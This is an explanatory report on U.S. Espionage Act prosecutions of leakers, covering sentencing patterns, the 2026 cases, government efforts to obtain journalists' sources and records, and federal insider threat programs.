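| Reagan | 1 | Samuel Morison |
| George W. Bush | 3 | Lawrence Franklin, Steven Rosen, Keith Weissman |
| Obama | 8 | Shamai Leibowitz, Thomas Drake, Chelsea Manning, Stephen Kim, Jeffrey Sterling, John Kiriakou, Edward Snowden, Donald Sachtleben |
| Trump, first term | 6 | Reality Winner, Terry Albury, Joshua Schulte, Daniel Hale, Henry Frese, Julian Assange |
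| Biden | 2 | Jack Teixeira, Asif Rahman |
| Trump, second term, to early December 2026 | At least 4 | Aurelio Perez-Lugones, Courtney Williams, James Comey, Ian Brinksman |

Whether several of these people count as leakers is debatable. Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, gave secrets to the lobbyists Rosen and Weissman, whom prosecutors accused of passing them to reporters and Israeli diplomats. Assange founded WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, so he was a publisher rather than a source. Teixeira posted documents in online chat groups, and other people spread them further.

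Other counts differ because they use different rules. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) counts eight people for Trump's first term. That figure includes people charged under laws other than the Espionage Act, such as a Treasury official who leaked reports of suspicious bank transactions, and leaves out Assange. The Tracker also marks Perez-Lugones as not charged under the Espionage Act, but the offenses in his indictment come from section 793, which is part of that Act.

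### The Morison ruling

Morison, a civilian analyst at a Navy intelligence center, worked part-time for the publisher of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. In 1984 he sent the magazine three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. A jury convicted him of theft and of violating sections 793(d) and (e), and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

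On appeal, Morison argued that Congress had written section 793 for spies, and that applying it to a leak to the press violated the First Amendment. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected both arguments. Judge Donald Russell wrote that the section covers anyone who willfully gives defense material to a person not entitled to receive it, and makes no exception for journalists. Congress had dealt with classic spying separately, in section 794. Russell also found no First Amendment right to hand over stolen government property.

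The other two judges agreed with the result but worried more about the press. One of them, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, took the First Amendment interests seriously and did not think the Act covered leaks that could only embarrass officials. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and President Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001.

The decision binds federal courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA, the Pentagon and the NSA have their headquarters, and in North Carolina. Perez-Lugones and Williams face charges in those states. No appeals court has held that the Act excludes leaks to the press.

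### Why prosecutions became more common

After *Morison*, prosecutors had the law on their side, but they didn't bring the next case in the table for 17 years. Their main difficulty was finding the source. Hundreds of officials might have read a leaked report, and the reporter would not say which of them had talked. Agencies also disliked trials, which could confirm a secret and expose more of it.

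Dennis Blair, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2009, learned that agencies had referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department in four years and that none had led to an indictment. He and Attorney General Eric Holder decided to pursue leakers harder. Some of the cases that followed, including Drake's and Sterling's, came from investigations begun under Bush.

By then agencies also kept electronic records of who opened a report, who entered a building and who called or emailed whom. The FBI matched Kim's access to an intelligence report on North Korea with his contacts with a Fox News reporter. The NSA found that six people had printed the report Winner leaked and that, of the six, only she had emailed the news outlet from her work computer. Such records rarely show what a person told a reporter, but they can be enough to convict. The jury convicted Sterling without seeing or hearing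 any message in which he disclosed the secret.

Computers also made leaks larger. Ellsberg spent months photocopying 7,000 pages, while Manning copied hundreds of thousands of files in much less time.

### What eight defendants received

The last column records what the defendant alleged or the documents indicated about the U.S. government, not what a court found.

| Defendant | Convicted under | Disclosure | Plea or trial | Sentence | Exposed alleged wrongdoing? |
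|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | Espionage Act and military law | About 700,000 war reports, diplomatic cables and other files, to WikiLeaks | Court-martial after a partial plea, 2013 | 35 years; Obama commuted it after about 7 | Partly; one file showed a helicopter attack that killed two Reuters employees |
| John Kiriakou, former CIA officer | Intelligence Identities Protection Act; prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act counts | A covert officer's name, to a journalist | Plea, 2012 | 30 months | Not in this disclosure; he had earlier confirmed waterboarding on television |
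| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | Espionage Act and other laws | A CIA plan to give Iran flawed nuclear designs, to the reporter James Risen | Jury trial, 2015; he denied being the source | 42 months | Yes, a reckless operation |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Espionage Act | One report on Russian hacking of election systems, to *The Intercept* | Plea, 2018 | 63 months | No; the hacking was Russian |
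| Terry Albury, FBI agent | Espionage Act | FBI rules on informants and surveillance, to *The Intercept* | Plea, 2018 | 48 months | Yes, racial and religious profiling |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst | Espionage Act | Documents on drone strikes, to *The Intercept* | Plea, 2021 | 45 months | Yes, deaths of people who were not targets |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Espionage Act | Documents on the war in Ukraine and other subjects, to chat groups on Discord | Plea, 2024 | 15 years | No |
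| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Espionage Act | Documents on Israeli plans to strike Iran, which appeared on Telegram | Plea, 2025 | 37 months | No |

Defendants who exposed alleged wrongdoing did not reliably get shorter sentences. Albury, Hale and Sterling each received more time than Rahman, whose documents exposed a military ally's plans. Sentence length tracked the amount disclosed more closely, since Manning and Teixeira released the most and got the longest terms. The Intercept noted in 2019 that the Justice Department had traditionally reserved the harshest penalties for people who leaked whole documents. Kim, who talked to a reporter about a report, received 13 months, and Frese, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who discussed intelligence reports with two reporters, received 30 months.

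Motive can still matter at sentencing. Hale told the court he had acted out of guilt over the drone program, and he received less than half of the roughly nine years prosecutors wanted.

About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, but leakers have additional reasons to do so. Computer records often prove that they had access to the documents and contact with the reporter, and a jury will not hear a defense based on the public interest. Each count can bring ten years in prison, so a defendant who admits one or two avoids the risk of conviction on many more. The rules on classified evidence make trials slow and expensive, and a defendant held without bail spends the delay in jail, as Winner did. But going to trial does not always bring a heavier punishment. The judge gave Sterling, who went to trial, three and a half years when the sentencing guidelines called for at least 19.

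### The cases of 2026

Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a Pentagon contractor, is accused of printing or copying classified reports at work and giving their contents to a reporter. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* (2026), the reporter worked on at least five articles containing the information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the information concerned Venezuela. A grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones on January 22 on five counts of transmission and one of retention. FBI agents had also searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter.

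Williams, who worked for the Army's secretive Delta Force unit until 2016, spoke on the record to the journalist Seth Harp about sexual harassment and discrimination there. Prosecutors allege that she also disclosed tactics and the names of unit members, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026). She faces four counts under section 793(d), and a magistrate judge put her under house arrest while she awaits trial.

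The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) objected that the complaint against her was vague about which secrets she had allegedly revealed and what danger this posed. Harp said in a statement carried by KSL NewsRadio that former Delta Force soldiers reveal similar information on podcasts "every day". Prosecutors also accuse her of disclosing information on her own social media accounts, according to The Standard's *US Army veteran charged with leaking classified information to journalist*. A trial would have to separate her complaints of harassment, which are not national defense information, from any details she revealed about operations, including soldiers' names and methods, which may be.

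The FBI arrested Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, on October 23. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving secrets to a romantic partner, knowing that the partner intended to publish them. The FBI's affidavit, summarized in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), relies on database logs, phone records and building records. The affidavit identifies him as the only person who opened all five classified reports and viewed all five matching articles. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but so far it comes only from the government.

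Comey, the former FBI director, is the most senior person charged under the Espionage Act over a leak to the press. On October 5 prosecutors charged him with two counts over a disclosure made to the *New York Times* exactly ten years earlier. His lawyers say the government alleges that someone else gave the reporter the information, and that inquiries in 2017 and 2019 ended without charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

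The date matters because charges under section 793 have a ten-year time limit. Prosecutors filed a "criminal information", a statement of charges that no grand jury has approved, although the Constitution requires an indictment for a federal felony unless the defendant waives it. Comey asked the court to dismiss the charges on October 9. Judge Trevor McFadden, who ruled against the government in the AI commission case, unsealed the papers on October 26.

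### Petraeus, Pho and Bolton

David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his biographer, who was also his lover, notebooks containing the names of covert officers and accounts of his talks with the president. He lied to the FBI about it while director of the CIA. In 2015 prosecutors let him plead guilty to a misdemeanor outside the Espionage Act, and he received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. James Cartwright, another retired general, admitted lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters, and President Obama pardoned him before sentencing.

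Junior employees and judges have noticed the difference. In 2018 Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer who had taken secret files home, was sentenced in a Maryland federal court. Judge George Russell asked whether Petraeus had spent a day in prison, answered himself, "Not one day," and then gave Pho five and a half years.

Bolton's case seems at first to answer this complaint. As national security adviser in Trump's first term, he sent two relatives diary entries containing top-secret information. A hacker believed to be linked to Iran later broke into his email. Bolton told the authorities about the hack but not about the secrets in the account, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor, John R. Bolton II, Pleads Guilty*. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of retaining national defense information, which resolved all 18 counts against him. A department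 statement printed in The Highland County Press' *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton II sentenced* describes his sentence as one for "transmission and retention", but he was convicted only of retention.

On December 4, Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced John Bolton to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years. Bolton had asked for probation, which the judge called "insufficient" (Associated Press, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*, 2026). Bolton also agreed to pay $2.25 million and must report to prison on February 8 (Chastain, *John Bolton to Serve Six Months in Prison for Mishandling Classified Information*, 2026). Chuang said the courts could not have "two sets of rules", one of them for the powerful.

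*Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon* (Gosztola, 2026) calls Bolton's prosecution retribution. Bolton had become one of Trump's best-known critics, and *Trump critic John Bolton gets six months behind bars* (Walker, 2026) describes his case as one of the administration's few wins against people it sees as enemies. By contrast, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the timing of air strikes in Yemen to a group chat that mistakenly included a journalist, Attorney General Pam Bondi indicated that she did not expect a criminal investigation. Trump himself had faced more than 30 Espionage Act counts over documents at his Florida home. A judge dismissed that case, and prosecutors dropped their appeal after he won the 2024 election.

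Critics of selective enforcement claim that high rank guarantees freedom from prison and that politics influences who gets charged. Bolton's sentence weakens the first claim, but only somewhat. Pho pleaded guilty to the same offense in the same court and received a sentence eleven times as long, although he had taken far more material. Bolton's sentence does not rebut the second claim. The case against him was not invented, since the investigation began under Biden and Bolton admitted the conduct. But so many officials break this law that a prosecutor with a bad motive can easily find a sound case to bring.

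### Why officials tolerate leaks

The government has severe laws against leaking but punishes few leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen, the legal scholar whose definition of a leak Mulligan and Elsea use, argued that this is partly because leakers are hard to catch, which was the usual explanation, and partly because senior officials benefit from a system that tolerates leaks.

Pozen's argument depends on plants, the anonymous disclosures that officials authorize. A president can use one to send another government a message without formally acknowledging it. Unauthorized leaks keep plants credible and deniable. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers would know that any secret in the newspaper had official approval. Strict enforcement would also frighten officials who make half-approved disclosures, which Pozen calls "pleaks".

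He adds that leaks help the executive branch keep its broad power over secrets. Congress and the press might demand tighter legal limits on classification if they did not expect to learn of important matters through leaks. Officials have other ways to control leaks, such as excluding a suspected leaker from meetings. In a survey published in 1986, 42 percent of former senior federal officials said they had leaked to the press.

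Pozen's theory fits the treatment of Petraeus and Cartwright better than it fits Comey's. It predicts that senior officials, who do most of the useful leaking, will be safest, and that prosecutors will concentrate on people who don't regularly trade information with reporters, such as contractors and soldiers. Most people in the table fit this pattern, but it would also appear if junior employees left clearer electronic trails and had worse lawyers. The theory is also hard to test because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the system. If prosecutors continue to charge former senior officials, whether a leak is tolerated may come to depend more on the leaker's loyalty to the president than on the leak's usefulness to the government.

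### Do prosecutions deter leaks?

Both the government and the press assume that prosecutions discourage leaks. An FBI statement after Williams's arrest called it "a message to any would-be leakers", as quoted in The Dissenter's *DOJ Targets Fort Bragg Whistleblower With Espionage Act Prosecution*. A spokesman for the *New York Times* said the charges against Comey were "designed to discourage sources".

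The best evidence that prosecutions deter leaks comes from reporters. For *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the ACLU interviewed 46 journalists, many of whom said that officials had become more afraid to talk, even about unclassified matters. The journalists also blamed electronic surveillance, which had been in the news since Snowden's disclosures. Such interviews can show that sources are afraid, but not how many stories went unpublished as a result.

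Still, leaks have continued. Agencies referred about 39 leaks a year to the Justice Department under Obama and more than 100 a year in 2017 and 2018, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained. This does not prove that leaks increased, because agencies may have become quicker to report them, but it suggests that eight prosecutions did not deter everyone. Some defendants knew the risk. Prosecutors say Williams wrote that she was "probably going to jail for life", according to Power 107's *Fort Bragg veteran facing espionage charges*.

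Research on crime in general suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That chance is still low for an official who talks to a reporter about a widely read memo, and much higher for one of only six people who opened a leaked file. Prosecutions therefore probably deter leaks most where few people know the secret. They may also deter cautious employees more than reckless ones, though nobody has measured this.

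### Proposals for a public-interest defense

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, proposed a defense in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014). Defendants would have to show that they reasonably believed they were exposing a substantial violation of law, or serious systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. They would also have to show that they had tried to limit the harm and had used a channel likely to inform the public. Hale and Albury would have had a serious argument under this test, and Manning a weaker one because she leaked so many files. Teixeira and Rahman would have had none. Snowden might have succeeded with the Verizon order and failed with the military documents.

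Representative Rashida Tlaib offered an amendment in 2022 that would have created a public-interest defense and required prosecutors to prove specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign government. It did not become law. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna have proposed a narrower bill, the Espionage Act Reform Act, which would protect journalists who receive secrets but would not give their sources a new defense.

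Since 2001, Canada has had a limited public-interest defense for intelligence staff and others permanently bound to secrecy. Defendants must have revealed an offense by someone carrying out official duties, and the court weighs the public interest for and against disclosure. They must also have first told their department and then an independent review body, unless the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defense in 2020, but Parliament passed a new national security law in 2023 without one.

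Opponents say that a public-interest defense would invite each of the roughly four million Americans with clearances to decide which secrets the country should keep. A junior analyst may see one alarming document without knowing the reasons behind it, and if the analyst is wrong, the verdict will come too late to repair the damage. To rebut the defense, prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets about the program, so a guilty defendant could gain by making the trial as broad as possible. Employees might also use authorized channels less if they expected a jury to forgive a leak.

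Supporters answer that the Classified Information Procedures Act already lets judges control secret evidence, and that few people would risk prison in the hope of persuading a jury. Requiring employees to try official channels first would answer the last objection, but only if those channels worked. The 2025 complaint against Tulsi Gabbard was held up for months awaiting directions from Gabbard herself, which suggests that an American version of the Canadian rule would need a deadline after which the employee could go elsewhere.

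## Searches, subpoenas and charges aimed at reporters

To convict a source, prosecutors have to show that the source passed on a secret, and the reporter is usually the best witness. For decades the Justice Department rarely sought evidence from reporters. In 2026 it searched one reporter's home, subpoenaed several other reporters and tried to get 18 months of journalists' records from LinkedIn. Judges limited or stopped most of these efforts. But no federal statute lets a reporter refuse to name a source, and no appeals court has decided whether the government may prosecute a reporter for publishing a secret.

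### Refusing to name a source

Reporters claim a right, known as the reporter's privilege, not to identify confidential sources in court. The Supreme Court considered it in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), after grand juries tried to question reporters who had watched people make hashish or had gained the trust of the Black Panthers. By five votes to four, the Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse a reporter from telling a grand jury about a crime. It made an exception for investigations conducted in bad faith, to disrupt a reporter's relationships with sources rather than to enforce the law.

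Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, added that judges should weigh each reporter's claim against the need for the testimony. Many lower courts used his opinion to establish a qualified privilege, which a strong enough need can overcome. In the Fourth Circuit, a judge asks whether the information is relevant, whether anyone can get it another way, and whether there is a compelling interest in it. Such tests have helped reporters mainly in civil cases. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to tell a grand jury about her source.

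The Fourth Circuit also decided the leading case on leaks. Prosecutors in Jeffrey Sterling's case subpoenaed James Risen to identify his source for a book chapter on the CIA's plan to give Iran flawed nuclear designs, according to the trial court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011). The trial judge excused him from naming the source, but the appeals court reversed her 2–1 in 2013. It held that a reporter has no privilege to withhold direct evidence of a crime when prosecutors ask for it in good faith. The crime Risen witnessed was the leak itself, so the ruling could apply to almost any reporter who receives classified information.

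Risen said he would go to jail rather than testify about his source. In May 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder promised that no reporter would go to jail for doing his job while Holder was in office. The government won in court when the Supreme Court declined to hear Risen's appeal in June, but prosecutors then decided not to call him at the trial, so he never had to name his source. The jury convicted Sterling without Risen's testimony.

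### Publishing a secret

Reporters have a better legal argument for publishing information than for refusing to name a source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host had played a tape of a union negotiator's phone call that an unknown person had illegally recorded. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not be punished for playing it, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue.

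The Court in *Bartnicki* did not decide whether the government may ever punish someone for publishing the truth, and the call was about teachers' pay, not military secrets. *Putting Press Freedom to the Test* (Manes, Roberts and Schumer, 2026) notes that Justice Potter Stewart had earlier named national defense as the most obvious subject on which secrecy might outweigh press freedom. The ruling also covers only publication, while Section 793(e) of the Espionage Act also covers keeping a document. A reporter who asks a source for a document has done more than the radio host did.

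In two cases this century, prosecutors used the Act against people outside government who had received secrets and passed them on. One was against Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) who were charged under President Bush. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the Act could apply to them even though they had never promised to keep secrets. He also refused to dismiss a charge of helping a source break the law, which Manes and colleagues say rested on acts such as inviting the source to a baseball game and providing a fax machine. Reporters cultivate sources in much the same way. But the judge required prosecutors to prove bad faith, and in 2009 they dropped the case. Other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

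The case against Julian Assange of WikiLeaks came closer to testing whether the Espionage Act can be used to punish publication. In 2019 a grand jury indicted him on 17 Espionage Act counts over the files that Chelsea Manning had copied. Most concerned obtaining documents, but three concerned only publishing them. Prosecutors argued he was not a journalist and said he had offered to help Manning crack a password. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. The judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already spent in a British prison.

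Assange's guilty plea set no precedent, and no court has ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him. But the government has now convicted someone who never held a clearance under the Espionage Act, for working with a source to get secrets and make them public. National security reporters also encourage sources to hand over documents. Manes and colleagues think a reporter's constitutional defenses would face "an uphill fight". Their view seems right for a charge of soliciting or keeping documents, but after *Bartnicki* it may be too pessimistic for a charge based on publication alone.

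### The Privacy Protection Act

A search warrant can expose more sources than a subpoena can, because agents take whole devices and the reporter has no chance to object first. The Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally forbids officials investigating a crime to search for or seize materials from people who intend to publish them, even if those people are not professional journalists. Notes, drafts and other "work product" get the most protection. Agents may seize other documents, but not work product, to prevent their destruction.

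A reporter loses the protection of the Privacy Protection Act if there is probable cause to believe that the reporter committed the crime under investigation. Officials normally can't use this exception when the alleged crime is simply having the materials, but Congress let them do so for national defense and classified information. If possessing a leaked document violates section 793(e) of the Espionage Act, officials can argue that any reporter who has one is a suspect. The Privacy Protection Act is therefore weakest in leak cases. It also does not restrict subpoenas, or demands for records that a telephone company holds. A reporter can sue for damages over a search that violated the Act, but a court cannot exclude the evidence for that reason alone.

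### The Justice Department's rules

Since 2013, three attorneys general have rewritten the department's own rules on getting information from journalists. In May 2013 Americans learned that prosecutors had secretly obtained call records for more than 20 Associated Press telephone lines, and that the FBI had got a warrant for the emails of James Rosen, a Fox News reporter, in the Stephen Kim case. The FBI's affidavit called Rosen an "aider, abettor, and/or coconspirator", which brought him within the exception for suspects, but prosecutors never charged him. Holder then barred the department from labeling a reporter a suspect if its only purpose was to investigate someone else.

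Attorney General Merrick Garland went much further in 2021, after news that the first Trump administration had secretly obtained the records of reporters at three news organizations. He prohibited prosecutors from using subpoenas or warrants to get reporters' records and testimony, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death. The department made this a regulation in 2022. Its inspector general later found that officials in the first Trump administration had skipped some steps the earlier rules required.

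In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's restrictions, and new rules took effect on May 1. They allow subpoenas, court orders and search warrants in leak investigations, even when the information was not classified. The rules still call these "extraordinary measures". Under the rules, prosecutors should first make all reasonable attempts to get the information elsewhere and should negotiate with the reporter, unless the attorney general decides negotiating would endanger the investigation or national security. The new rules omit Holder's ban on labeling reporters as suspects. The department has long maintained that none of these rules gives a reporter enforceable rights.

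### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

Natanson covers the federal workforce for the *Washington Post*. She had gained almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies in a year. Prosecutors wanted evidence about one of those sources, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, the contractor accused of giving her classified reports.

Judge William Porter's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) describes how they got the warrant. Porter rejected the first application on January 12 because it seemed aimed at her sources in general. The next day he rejected more drafts, then signed a warrant limited to records from or about Perez-Lugones since October. The FBI arrived at 6:05 the following morning and took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and a fitness watch. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which provides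 legal help to journalists, says the department had never before searched a reporter's home in a national security leak investigation.

The application did not mention the Privacy Protection Act. Porter admitted he had not known about the Act and noted that the warrant was one of 46 the government had requested that week. He put more of the blame on the department, where senior lawyers had worked on the application. The prosecutor told him he had omitted the Act because he thought its exception for suspects applied. But the application hadn't said that Natanson was not a target. Porter learned that from the news. He wrote that he might well have refused the warrant and told prosecutors to use a subpoena instead.

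At a hearing in February, Porter asked the government to promise not to use evidence of other crimes that its agents might find on the devices, and it refused. Its lawyers proposed that a "filter team" of officials separate from the prosecutors sort the files, and argued that Natanson remained free to publish. Porter answered that she had lost her notes, her drafts and access to her sources, who had stopped contacting her. On February 24 he ruled that the court would search the devices itself. The government could keep what the warrant covered, and everything else had to go back to her. He declined to order the devices' immediate return because they might contain top-secret material.

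The government took its objections to a more senior judge, Anthony Trenga, who upheld Porter's order on May 4 in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the same court. Trenga held that the Privacy Protection Act barred the government from searching the protected materials in this case. Prosecutors had relied on the Fourth Circuit's ruling against Risen, but Trenga found Natanson's case different because Risen had refused to give relevant evidence, while Natanson was protecting more than a thousand documents that had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones. The Reporters Committee's timeline, *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), lists no later ruling, and the orders leave the court to finish the review.

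### Matthew Cole and the SEAL mission

Cole, a freelance reporter, co-wrote a *New York Times* article in September 2025 about a failed 2019 mission in North Korea, in which Navy SEALs trying to plant a listening device killed several unarmed North Koreans. The article also reported that the first Trump administration had not told key members of Congress about the mission, so the leak supplied information that the executive branch should have given the intelligence committees.

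Two months later the department ordered AT&T to turn over Cole's call records. On February 9, 2026, it subpoenaed his testimony and two years of notes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*. In July a magistrate judge recommended that the court deny his motion to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. The district court scheduled a hearing on his objections for November 19. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026), updated November 20, records no decision.

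The Fourth Circuit's ruling against Risen makes Cole's case hard to win, because it binds the court in his case too. He has a stronger argument about the subpoena's scope. According to the Reporters Committee, which filed a brief supporting him, the subpoena covers two dozen confidential sources, most of whom may have had nothing to do with the leak. If Cole loses and still refuses to testify, he could face fines or jail, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources*.

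### The Air Force One subpoenas

In July the *Times* reported that security concerns had kept President Trump from flying home from Turkey on his new Air Force One, a gift from Qatar. Two days after the first article, prosecutors subpoenaed *Times* reporters to testify before a grand jury. They soon demanded telephone records too, and mistakenly included the numbers of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses.

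At a July 23 hearing in Manhattan, Judge Arun Subramanian asked how the subpoenas could be a last resort, as precedent and the Justice Department's own policy required. The prosecutor said they were, given what prosecutors knew then. He also argued that the attorney general's approval could override the protections for journalists (NPR, *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge*, 2026). Subramanian said he would quash the subpoenas if the government did not withdraw them. Prosecutors withdrew their demands for testimony from three New York Times reporters that day, after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, 2026).

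The articles raised a real security question because they described weaknesses in the president's aircraft. The plane's condition was also a matter of public interest, and Trump later said it would be out of use for further work. The government could have looked for the source among the officials who knew of the concerns before it turned to the reporters. A Justice Department spokesperson said the judge had kept "core evidence" from the grand jury and that the investigation would continue.

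### The LinkedIn ruling

Another leak investigation began after a news organization published an article about a top-secret military operation abroad. Court papers don't name the organization, but press reports suggest the investigation may also concern the North Korea story. Judge Elizabeth Hanes ordered LinkedIn to give prosecutors 18 months of records of several journalists' contacts on the site. The government wanted metadata, which can show who contacted whom and when, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026).

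LinkedIn appealed, and on November 10 the Fourth Circuit ruled unanimously that the order was "substantially overbroad". The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in those 18 months, and the records would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on LinkedIn for those stories. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had taken the press's interests seriously in Morison's appeal 38 years earlier, wrote for the court that a judge may not approve a request just because the company can easily collect the records, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

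The court refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order entirely, so the government could still seek the journalists' records. It told Hanes to narrow the order after weighing national security against press freedom, but said she had been right to give investigators considerable latitude. She could limit the order to the weeks before the article appeared, for example, or to people who knew about the operation, and either version could still lead investigators to the source.

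The case reached the appeals court because LinkedIn challenged the demand it received. The department got Cole's telephone records secretly, so Cole could not challenge the demand for them.

### Catherine Herridge's petition

Private litigants also try to identify reporters' sources. In 2017 Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation into whether Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online university in Virginia, had concealed past service in the Chinese military. Prosecutors never charged Chen. She sued the FBI and the Justice Department under the Privacy Act, which lets people seek damages when the government mishandles information about them. She then subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had leaked information about her.

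A judge ordered Herridge to answer and fined her $800 a day when she refused. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2025, and she asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In August 2026 a judge suspended the fine until the Court acts and returned the $14,400 she had paid. The justices could decide as early as December whether to take the case, according to *The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources* (Stern, 2026).

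Stern, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, argues that confidential sources matter more than damages that could be as low as $1,000. But if officials leaked Chen's file unlawfully, a privilege for Herridge could leave Chen with no way to prove it. A leak about an uncharged private citizen also does little to restrain a secret program. A Supreme Court ruling could create a stronger privilege, but could also take away the limited one that lower courts now recognize.

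### The government's case

Ordinary citizens have to testify about crimes they witness, and in a leak case the crime is the conversation with the reporter. An agency's logs rarely show what an employee told a reporter, and the messages between the two may be deleted. Natanson and Perez-Lugones had set theirs to delete after a day, which was one reason Porter approved the warrant.

Reporters may also keep classified material on devices that a foreign intelligence service could break into, so the government has good reason to want it back. Its lawyers argued that only trained officials could recognize classified details in Natanson's notes, and that a judge might return some to her by mistake. A reporter's privilege would also protect a source who endangered soldiers as well as one who exposed a crime, because the judge would have to decide without knowing who the source was. It would also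 require a definition of who counts as a journalist, which the Supreme Court was reluctant to provide in *Branzburg*.

These are good arguments for demanding evidence about a particular leak when investigators have no other evidence, but much weaker ones for taking everything a reporter has. Investigators already had messages in which Natanson and Perez-Lugones discussed the information he provided (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices*). In an earlier case, prosecutors insisted that they needed Risen's testimony and then won without it.

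### What rests on law and what on restraint

| Government action | Limits in law | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a court to forbid publication | Strong; the government must show that grave harm is close to certain | Whether to ask |
| Searching a reporter's home or devices | Privacy Protection Act, with a broad exception for suspects | Whether to treat the reporter as a suspect |
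| Collecting records of a reporter's contacts | In the Fourth Circuit, the judge must reject an overbroad demand | Whether to seek them, and often whether to do so secretly |
| Demanding testimony about one source | Almost none in the Fourth Circuit if the prosecution is in good faith | Whether to force the reporter to testify |
| Charging a reporter | Unsettled | Whether to bring charges |

In 2026 the courts mainly protected sources whom the government was not investigating. Natanson's other sources and the people behind nearly 1,000 stories now have some legal protection that did not depend on the department's goodwill. But an official who exposed a secret program would be the person under investigation, and in the Fourth Circuit, which includes the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA, would have little more protection than Risen's source had in 2013.

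Official restraint matters a great deal to that source, and there is less of it than before. Holder could promise not to jail Risen, and Bondi could drop Holder's other promises with a memo. The department has not charged any of the reporters in these cases. But Manes and colleagues note reports that Trump is eager to use the Espionage Act against news organizations as well as their sources. If he did, the courts would have to rule on a question they have avoided since 1917.

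Congress could give reporters a firmer right to protect their sources. In January 2024 the House passed the PRESS Act without opposition. It would have stopped federal officials from forcing reporters to identify sources, or getting reporters' records from technology companies, except for purposes such as preventing terrorism or imminent violence. That November Trump told Republicans to kill the bill, and the Senate never passed it.

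## Insider threat programs, automation and the chance of a leak

Prosecutors and judges deal with leaks after they happen. Since 2011, federal agencies have also had to run insider threat programs, which vet and monitor cleared staff to try to prevent leaks, spying and violence. Auditors have found many of these programs incomplete. The chance of a leak may depend more on how many people know a secret than on how closely an agency watches them. AI could greatly reduce that number by doing research that now takes large teams.

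### From WikiLeaks to continuous vetting

After Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of files in 2010, President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). According to a White House fact sheet, the order required every agency with classified networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, set up an insider threat program and check its own compliance. Detailed rules followed in *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (The White House, 2012).

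Defense One's *DOD coming up short on insider threat safeguards, GAO says* (2015) lists the six standards, which require an agency to name a senior official, staff the program, give that staff access to the information they need, combine and analyze the information, monitor network use, and train employees to recognize threats. Agencies had until May 2013 to create their programs. Edward Snowden, who had been copying NSA files since the previous summer, left for Hong Kong that month. The NSA then began requiring two people for some tasks that a system administrator could previously do alone.

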